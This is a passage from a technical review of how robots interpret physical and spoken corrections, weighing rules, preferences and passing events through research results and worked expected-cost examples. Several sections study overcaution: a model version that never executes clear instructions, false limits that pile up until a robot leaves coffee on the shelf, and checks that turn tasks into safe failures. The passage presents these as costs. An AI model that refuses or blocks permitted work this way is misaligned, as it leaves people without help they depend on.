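The square means "at all times", and $d$ is the mug's distance from the laptop in metres. When the hand leaves, the condition becomes false and the limit stops applying, so the robot doesn't have to forget anything. This works only if the robot can detect the hand. If it can't detect what prompted a push, it needs a copy of its old weights to go back to, and either a timer or a person who tells it when things are back to normal. In the navigation design, operators write all the rules before the robot starts, and the design assumes that the translation from English into formulas is correct.

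That assumption is risky because people exaggerate. *ASTOR* (2026) describes a system, outside robotics, that turns written requests into optimisation problems. On 180 travel-planning requests, the system turned 17 of the 124 preferences into hard limits and 5 of the 116 hard limits into preferences. Most of these errors did no harm. In another request, from a makerspace, the writers called their strongest preference "the one thing we will not trade", and the system wrongly made it a hard constraint. Someone who says "never put coffee near my laptop" may likewise be happy for the mug to pass half a metre away on a crowded table.

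Words can also settle how widely a correction applies. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a person tells a robot "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" and a language model edits the robot's list of features. It adds distance from the laptop, widens this to distance from any electronics, and removes a feature about a bowl that no longer matters. The widened feature also applies to the phone next to the laptop, so the person doesn't need to make a second correction. However, the method uses language only to choose the features. It learns their weights from demonstrations, and the result is again a weighted sum.

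### Vague instructions and labelled corrections

The robot can sometimes work out what a vague instruction refers to by comparing what the person did with what they would have done without any special wish. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) tested this with a robot arm carrying a mug near a table, a laptop and a person. They gave a language model a short instruction such as "Stay away", a demonstration, and the shortest path between the demonstration's start and end points. If the demonstration bends away from the laptop and the shortest path doesn't, "Stay away" probably means "Stay away from the laptop".

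The model's suggestions included the intended instruction 76.4% of the time, and listing every object doesn't explain this score because the model usually made only one suggestion. A second step marks which parts of the robot's state matter, such as the positions of the gripper and the laptop. On a scale where 1 is perfect, these marks scored 0.67 with vague instructions, 0.78 with clarified ones and 0.88 with instructions that were clear from the start. The robot then learns a reward from the demonstrations, with a penalty if changing a part of the state marked irrelevant changes the reward. The method tolerates some mistakes in the marks because the robot can still use information that the language model wrongly marked irrelevant.

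Hwang and colleagues used full demonstrations, but a robot could compare a corrected path with its planned one in the same way. Either comparison only fills in an object or verb missing from the instruction. Even a complete instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" could be a rule, a preference or a request that applies only for the next ten seconds.

In Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, the person gives the robot more to work with. They take control when it is about to fail, show it what to do, describe the correction in a sentence, and label its type. The robot runs a vision-language-action model, a trained network that turns camera images and an instruction into motion. For each type of correction, a second model writes a small program that computes a cost:

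$$C=C_{\text{gate}}\,\big(C_{\text{correction}}+\lambda\,C_{\text{task}}\big)$$

The gate is 1 when the correction is relevant and 0 otherwise. The correction term measures how badly the robot is repeating the old mistake, and the task term keeps it making progress. The system checks that the score from the gate and correction term was higher before the person took over than during the takeover, and that it would have triggered before each recorded takeover. If either check fails, the second model revises the program. During later tasks, when the score passes a threshold, the robot samples several motions and carries out the one with the lowest predicted cost.

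With three to six corrections per task, a real arm completed an average of 61.0% of the stages of its tasks, compared with 35.1% with the next best method. The programs also transferred to new scenes. The researchers taught one program with a single correction about a mug hitting the steam handle of a coffee machine, then steered the robot towards the handle in ten new scenes, and the program detected and prevented the collision every time.

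The gate is a promising way to represent a passing event because it can specify when a correction applies. If someone pushes a mug away from a laptop because they are reaching for the keyboard, the right gate is "a hand is near the laptop". But a gate of "the mug is near the laptop" would also pass both checks, since both conditions were true before the person stepped in. Only the person's description could tell the two gates apart. The labels name a behaviour, such as avoiding the steam handle, but don't specify how binding it is or how long it lasts. Adding "always" or "just this once" to a label would take the person a second, but the method couldn't use it. The method also couldn't enforce a limit, because it chooses the best of the motions it has sampled, even if all of them break the rule.

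### Choosing when to ask

If the person doesn't volunteer a reason, the robot can ask for one. Asking interrupts the person, and a badly timed question can also be unsafe. Pathak and Krishna (2026) note in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* that a robot holding an unstable object may need to reach a safe point before it speaks. A robot holding hot coffee near someone's hand should yield first and ask once the mug is on the table.

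Whether a question is worth asking depends on how much trouble asking causes, how bad a mistake would be, and how often the robot would be right without help. Pathak and Krishna tested whether six fairly small open vision-language models weigh these factors sensibly. Each model saw images of a simulated arm that had failed to find, grasp or move an object. It could act on its own diagnosis or ask a scripted helper that gave the right cause 80% of the time.

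The models diagnosed failures from the images no better than a rule that always names the most common cause. One answer from the helper raised accuracy to between 70% and 81% for the four models with enough data on asking. But none of the six adjusted how often it asked to suit the penalty for asking. Three asked every time, whether the stated penalty for a question was equal to one retry or ten. Another asked in only 19% to 29% of cases, even when the penalty was low. The models' stated confidence was no guide either. One gave 50 for every failed grasp, and another gave 100 even when it answered that the cause couldn't be determined. Larger models may do better, but the researchers' advice to measure a model's accuracy beforehand and use that to decide when it should ask is sensible for any model.

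A robot should also check its own sensors before asking a person. A simple classifier using force data identified the cause of failed grasps 99% of the time, compared with 55% for the best image classifier. For corrections, the camera may be the useful sensor. If it shows a hand moving towards the keyboard just before the push, the robot has good evidence of a passing event and may not need to ask.

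The robot also has to understand the answer. Pathak and Krishna had the helper give the same information in everyday language. For example, "it's tucked behind the other thing" became "only half of the thing you're aiming for is visible". Accuracy after asking fell from 79% to 54% for one model and from 77% to 48% for another, while two others lost much less. Similarly, a robot listening for "always" or "for now" might miss that "well, I was just grabbing my phone" means the push was momentary.

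Questions can also be too frequent to be worth it. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, simulated a household robot that helps someone over several days and may ask what they want before it acts. They score it by

$$U=\frac{\text{accuracy}}{1+\text{questions per step}}$$

A robot that never asks and is right 60% of the time scores 0.60, the same as one that asks at every second step and is right 90% of the time. A robot that asks at every step and is always right scores 0.50. Robots that could ask generally helped better than ones that couldn't, but the one that asked most often was not the most efficient. The learned policies tended to ask when uncertain and to rely more on past interactions once those became informative.

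That pattern suits corrections, since a robot could ask about the laptop once and remember the answer. The score suits them less well because it penalizes every question equally, as He and colleagues acknowledge. It also penalizes every wrong action equally, so bringing the wrong cup would lower it as much as pouring coffee near someone's hand.

### What to ask after a push

None of these studies had a robot ask whether a push reflected a rule, a preference or a passing event. Pathak and Krishna raise part of this problem. They discuss people who respond by guiding the arm instead of speaking, and leave open whether such an intervention is "a one-time rescue or a reusable correction".

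A robot could clarify most of a correction's meaning with two short questions. It could ask "Should I do that next time too?" to learn how long the wish lasts, and "Even if it takes much longer?" to learn how binding it is. The second question is also safer than observation, because the detour can be hypothetical. But people may predict their own behaviour badly and insist on a ten-minute detour that they would never tolerate in practice. If the person later lets the mug cross when the table is crowded, the robot should give that more weight than the earlier answer.

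There is a case for asking more open questions. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BRIDGE, a system that lets people adjust a robot's motion by speaking while it touches them, for example to scratch an itch. If someone says "This doesn't feel good", BRIDGE changes nothing and asks what they would like. It deliberately offers no options, so that the person decides what to adjust. In a study with 18 older adults, participants rated BRIDGE as more interactive and more transparent than a version that made the same adjustments without speaking. But an open question about a push may get an answer like "just keep it away from there", which again doesn't specify how long or how strictly the restriction applies. A robot could ask an open question first, then a specific one only if the answer leaves this unclear.

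BRIDGE also lets people say "Undo that", which is a simple way to end a temporary correction if they remember to say it and the robot can still identify which change they mean. BRIDGE keeps only the most recent exchange in its conversation history, so the command works best right after the change.

### When the person is mistaken

Most methods that learn from spoken corrections assume that the speaker is right. *Knowing When to Yield* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies what a robot should do when the speaker may be wrong. In its text-only simulation, a scripted speaker tells a household robot where to find an object, and half of these claims are false. The robot can accept the claim, reject it, go and look, or ask the speaker. For each option, it adds the effort of looking or asking to the harm from a wrong decision, and it picks the option with the lowest expected total.

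In one example, a speaker says a saltshaker is in a cabinet. The robot has no evidence either way, and looking takes less effort than asking, so it opens the cabinet, finds a glass bottle and a plate, and rejects the claim. The robot counts an object as absent from a place only after seeing everything there, so it couldn't have rejected the claim just because it hadn't seen the saltshaker yet.

The best version had also learned in training where objects usually are, so it could skip some checks. It made 4 errors across 308 test cases, while a version that used this training without looking or asking made 32. The comparison with a version that could ask but not look was inconclusive, so the study doesn't establish that looking is better than asking the speaker. Every version completed every task, which suggests that the false claims mostly caused delays.

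This works because a claim about a saltshaker is true or false whatever the speaker wants. The robot can't open a cabinet to find out whether a person means "never over the laptop". But many corrections depend partly on facts. If someone pushes the arm away from a pile of papers and says "careful, my laptop's under there", the robot can look under the papers. If it finds only a notebook, the person was wrong about this pile, but they may still want the robot to keep coffee away from the laptop, wherever it is.

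## What each misreading costs

If nobody explains a push and the robot can't ask, the robot has to act on a guess. A push has three possible meanings, and each can be mistaken for either of the other two, so there are six possible misreadings.

| The push was | The robot treats it as | What happens to the mug |
|---|---|---|
| A limit | A preference | The arm goes round the laptop until boxes make the detour long, then carries coffee across |
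| A limit | A passing event | The arm crosses the laptop on the next trip |
| A preference | A limit | The arm refuses a narrow gap that the person would have accepted, and leaves the coffee on the shelf if there is no other way |
| A preference | A passing event | The arm passes as close as before, and the person has to push it again |
| A passing event | A limit | The arm avoids that part of the table for good, though the hand is long gone |
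| A passing event | A preference | The arm makes a needless detour whenever there is room |

When a robot stores a constraint as a preference, the error is especially easy to miss because the arm seems to have learned the rule. It may go around the laptop for months, then pass over it when the table gets crowded enough, and by then nobody is standing by to stop it.

### Why the likeliest reading can be the wrong choice

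This example reuses the probabilities from the earlier one, in which one push left the robot with 0.2 for a limit, 0.5 for a preference and 0.3 for a passing event. The penalties below are invented, with a large one for a ruined laptop and a small one for a needless detour.

| The robot acts as if the push was | Cost if it was a limit | Cost if it was a preference | Cost if it was a passing event | Expected cost |
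|---|---|---|---|---|
| A limit | 0 | 2 | 4 | **2.2** |
| A preference | 20 | 0 | 1 | 4.3 |
| A passing event | 30 | 3 | 0 | 7.5 |

Each expected cost is the sum of the costs in its row, weighted by the beliefs, so the first is $0.2\times 0+0.5\times 2+0.3\times 4=2.2$. The robot should act as if there were a limit, even though a preference is two and a half times as likely. If the other two readings keep their ratio of 5 to 3, this remains the best choice until the probability of a limit falls below about 11%.

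A question that costs 1 and settles the matter is better still, because the total cost is then 1. But the answer has to be reliable. Suppose it gives the right reading 80% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time. Even if the robot makes the best use of every answer, its mistakes cost 1.29 on average, and asking the question brings the total to 2.29. Acting on a limit without asking would cost slightly less.

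The result also depends on false limits being a minor nuisance. For someone who can't carry their own drinks, a robot that leaves the coffee on the shelf has failed at its job. If false limits cost three times as much, the first row becomes 0, 6 and 12, and its expected cost rises to 6.6. Treating the push as a preference, with an expected cost of 4.3, is then the better guess. It becomes the better guess once the cost of false limits roughly doubles. Asking a reliable question is still the best option, and it lowers the expected cost by more than before.

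Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, applies the same rule to written instructions. A language model estimates how likely an instruction is to be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and the robot then executes it, asks about it or refuses it, whichever has the lowest expected cost. Executing an unsafe instruction costs 20, refusing a clear one costs 4, and asking costs 1 if the instruction was clear and 2 if it was unsafe. If those are the only two possibilities and $p$ is the probability that the instruction is clear, the expected costs are

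$$\text{execute: }20(1-p)\qquad \text{ask: }p+2(1-p)\qquad \text{refuse: }4p$$

The robot should therefore execute only when $p$ is above 18/19, or about 95%, refuse when $p$ is below 40%, and ask in between. If an operator changes a cost, the thresholds change without retraining. Derner describes the costs as statements of what the operator values, not as estimates of damage, and this also applies to the price of the laptop in the example above.

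On household instructions, this method averaged a cost of 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for language models that decided without it. It executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. In two new robot settings, its advantage was statistically significant in only half of the comparisons.

The study also measured overcaution. A simpler version of the method based its confidence only on how often ten answers from the model agreed. With two of the six model set-ups, it never executed a clear instruction. Unanimous agreement is the strongest evidence this version can get, so it never acts if that leaves its confidence below the threshold. On a separate smart-home benchmark, this had a cost of 0.49 per instruction, compared with 0.13 and 0.09 for the full method.

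### Keeping track of what the robot doesn't know

A robot can also limit the effect of its errors by keeping track of its uncertainty. The weight update that Bajcsy and colleagues derived produces a single best estimate, and the robot then plans as if that estimate were right. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) gives an example of how this can go wrong. Someone pushes an arm away from a laptop near a table, and because the push also moves the arm away from the table, the robot learns to avoid both. It has good evidence about the laptop and poor evidence about the table, but its weights don't record the difference.

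Their remedy is a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating something hidden from noisy measurements. The hidden quantity is the person's weights, and the measurement is the features of the corrected path. The update looks familiar, except that a matrix $K$ replaces the fixed learning rate:

$$\hat\theta^{t+1}=\hat\theta^{t}+K\big(\Phi(\xi_h^t)-\Phi(\xi_r^t)\big)$$

$$K=(P^t+M)H^\top\big[H(P^t+M)H^\top+N\big]^{-1},\qquad P^{t+1}=(I-KH)(P^t+M)$$

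$P$ is the covariance of the estimate, which measures how unsure the robot is about each weight. $M$ accounts for some drift in what the person wants, and $N$ accounts for clumsy corrections. $H$ measures how much the features of the best path would change if the weights changed.

Suppose, using invented numbers and treating each weight separately, that both weights start with a variance of 1, $M=0$ and $N=0.25$. The arm's path depends strongly on the laptop weight ($H=0.5$) and only slightly on the table weight ($H=0.1$). After one push, the laptop weight's variance falls to 0.5, while the table weight's falls only to 0.96. These variances record that the robot has learned about the laptop and almost nothing about the table.

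When nobody is there to correct it, the robot can plan for the worst plausible case:

$$\xi=\arg\max_{\xi}\ \min_{\gamma\in\Gamma}\ \gamma\cdot\Phi(\xi)$$

The set $\Gamma$ contains the estimated weights and versions shifted up or down by one standard deviation. Suppose crossing 20 cm of the table would save 10 cm of path, and the robot estimates the table weight as 0 per metre with a standard deviation of 1. At the estimated weight, crossing carries no penalty. In the worst case the penalty is 0.2, while going round adds only 0.1, so the cautious robot goes round. As further corrections reduce the standard deviation, the robot becomes less cautious, whereas a false limit would stay. At a standard deviation of 0.3, the worst-case penalty is only 0.06 and the robot crosses.

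Losey and O'Malley tested the filter with a simulated person who corrected only one point of each path, which violates the filter's assumption about noise. The filter still approached the right weights faster than the ordinary update and obtained more of the available reward. A version that also chose the scene for each correction had its greatest advantage when the robot's estimate was good for one weight and poor for the other. The scenes can be virtual, so a person could in principle correct a simulated arm carrying coffee toward a laptop on a crowded table, without risking a real spill.

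These results are about how fast the robot learns. The paper illustrates the cautious paths but doesn't measure how many mistakes they prevent. The shifted weights are still finite, so worst-case planning protects a person whose preference is stronger than the robot thinks, but not someone with an absolute rule.

### Limits that learning can't change

Another design keeps the most serious limits out of the learning. Narcomey and colleagues give their robot its requirements as planning goals and let it learn only preferences, such as whether to leave the kitchen cupboards closed, from ten choices between pairs of simulated runs. When the simulated user always chose consistently, the best version identified all three of the user's preferences 72% of the time. At a noise level the researchers call typical, no version did so more than 22% of the time. Keeping the requirements separate limits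 the damage from these errors, because a robot with the wrong preferences may leave a cupboard open but will still set the table.

Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints*, also separate preferences from constraints, for a robot that tidies tables. The robot learns preferences from instructions and from the way people rearrange things in daily life, sometimes without meaning to teach it. Separately, feedback about collisions or objects that would fall over rules out plans that can't work. These constraints cover only what is physically possible, so the robot would have to learn a household rule about coffee and laptops as a preference, and the worst error in the mug example would remain possible.

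A fixed limit can also be applied to a trained policy's actions before they reach the motors. In *CarryOn*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) predict where the gripper and the object it carries will be over the next few actions, and block any action that would bring either too close to an obstacle. They tested this on a policy that others had trained on safe demonstrations. In 900 simulated runs, the share with a safety violation fell from 52.6% to 6.1%.

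The share of runs that finished the task without a violation barely changed, from 25.3% to 25.6%. It follows that the share with neither a violation nor a finished task rose from about 22% to 68%. The check turned unsafe runs into safe failures, which is an improvement when a hand is in the way. But when the researchers put an obstacle in the way of a real arm, it finished without contact in all 20 runs with the check and in none of the 20 without it.

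### Limits that can lapse

A robot could act on a provisional limit at once and keep it until the evidence confirms or removes it. It can decide whether to keep the limit by comparing expected costs. In the earlier example, a second push in the same setting moved the beliefs to 0.38, 0.59 and 0.03. Acting on a limit then costs 1.3 on average and acting on a preference costs 7.6, so the limit stays. If the person next lets the mug cross when the detour is long, the beliefs become 0.03, 0.92 and 0.05. Acting on a limit now costs 2.0 and acting on a preference costs 0.7, so the robot should reduce the limit to a preference.

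Letting limits expire on a timer would be simpler but more dangerous. If a real limit expires after a week, the arm carries coffee over the laptop on the eighth day, when the person has probably stopped watching. It would be safer for the robot to ask about the limit when the timer runs out. The robot could also wait to ask until the limit first makes a trip much longer or impossible. Until then, a limit and a strong preference lead to the same trips, so waiting does little harm unless the push was about a passing event. This reasoning is based on the harm each mistake would do, and no experiment with pushes seems to have tested it.

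Once a robot stores a requirement, it needs a way to revise it. In CarryOn, Wang and colleagues keep a written profile of each user, with a separate heading for standing prohibitions. A language model decides what to write there, with instructions to leave out wishes that apply only today, such as not wanting meat at one meal. The system replaces an old preference when the user gives a new one, and deletes a preference that the user takes back. In tests with a real arm making sandwiches, the robot got all 24 subtasks right when it relied on a stored preference, and 20 of 24 right after the user had changed it.

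The same study tested whether the robot could update its records of where things are. When the researchers swapped ingredients hidden under lids, the robot chose 9 of 12 subtasks correctly. In simulation, they moved objects and checked whether the robot recorded the new location and removed the old one. It did both in 76 of 88 trials when the request was in words and 77 of 88 when it was a photograph, so the record was still wrong in about one trial in eight.

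A false constraint is likely to be harder to correct than a false preference, because a robot that obeys the constraint won't encounter evidence against it. For example, as long as the robot keeps coffee away from the laptop, it won't find out that nobody would have minded.

A written record is simple to delete, but if the robot has trained a neural network on the push, the lesson can be hard to remove. In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated robots that learned from several scripted users in turn, then tried to remove everything one user had taught. When users took over control completely, repeating the training without that user's sessions worked, as long as the rest stayed in their original order. When users only nudged the robot, none of the tested methods fully worked.

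The difficulty is that a nudge mixes the person's action with the robot's own:

$$a=(1-\alpha)\,a^{\text{robot}}+\alpha\,a^{\text{person}}$$

With $\alpha=0.3$, 70% of the recorded action comes from the robot, including whatever earlier users taught it. A misread push could presumably spread in the same way. If an arm has wrongly learned to avoid one corner of the table, it will already be avoiding that corner when people next nudge it, and the recorded actions will include the mistake.

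Ignoring a person's new corrections doesn't fully remove a habit they have already taught the robot. In one test with full takeovers, the remaining users all opposed a habit that the removed user had taught. After eight more rounds of training, 15% of the habit was left, because the robot was still training on the removed user's old corrections. Deleting those corrections from the stored data reduced this to about 2%.

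### When caution piles up

Under the first set of costs, a robot in doubt about a single push should assume a limit, but this policy becomes worse as false limits accumulate. If any given push has a 20% chance of marking a limit, a robot that treats ten pushes about ten different places as limits will hold eight false ones on average. The first may add a few centimetres to a trip, and the eighth may close the last route to the table. The cost of a false limit therefore grows with the number the robot already has, and once that cost has doubled, the calculation favours treating the push as a preference. A false limit can also do worse than delay the coffee, because avoiding one place sends the mug through another, where a child might be sitting.

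Some of those limits would come from corrections that were not improvements. Such corrections were common in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study, even though the participants were familiar with operating robots remotely. False limits, like unintended learning, also give people more to undo.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, explain why learned limits tend to forbid too much. The limit that best fits demonstrations of a single task may forbid everything the expert didn't do. That does no harm in the old task but fails in the next one, where the robot may need to go somewhere the expert had no reason to visit. They instead look for one limit that fits several tasks. If someone carries plates across the corner that the robot avoids when carrying coffee, the corner itself can't be forbidden. This argument about how the learning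 works suggests that a robot should be slow to extend a limit from one task to all of them.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) measured how much extra effort caution requires by simulating a small drone in a maze. Five demonstrations had revealed five obstacles but very little about their size. Each planner was scored by how hard the drone had to work its controls, with lower scores being better. A planner that avoided everything that might be an obstacle reached the goal with a score of 6.29. Their planner weighed the effort of each route against the chance that it was blocked, kept alternative plans ready, and averaged 1.28. A third planner, which was optimistic about unexplored space, averaged 5.51 because it tended to explore a probable dead end.

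In another of their tests, the drone carried a load of unknown weight past obstacles of uncertain size. No path could satisfy every possible limit in the time allowed, so the excessive caution that hurt performance in the maze was impossible here. The planner that weighed the risks broke an average of 0.54 limits per run, while one that avoided only what was certainly forbidden broke 9.10.

The comparison is biased towards risk-taking in one respect, because the drone could see obstacles in the maze from two metres away and turn before it hit them. It therefore lost little by trying a doubtful route. A robot arm carrying coffee towards a laptop can't sense whether its owner forbids moving coffee over it. Unless the owner is there to push the arm away again, the robot will carry the coffee over the laptop without learning that this was forbidden.
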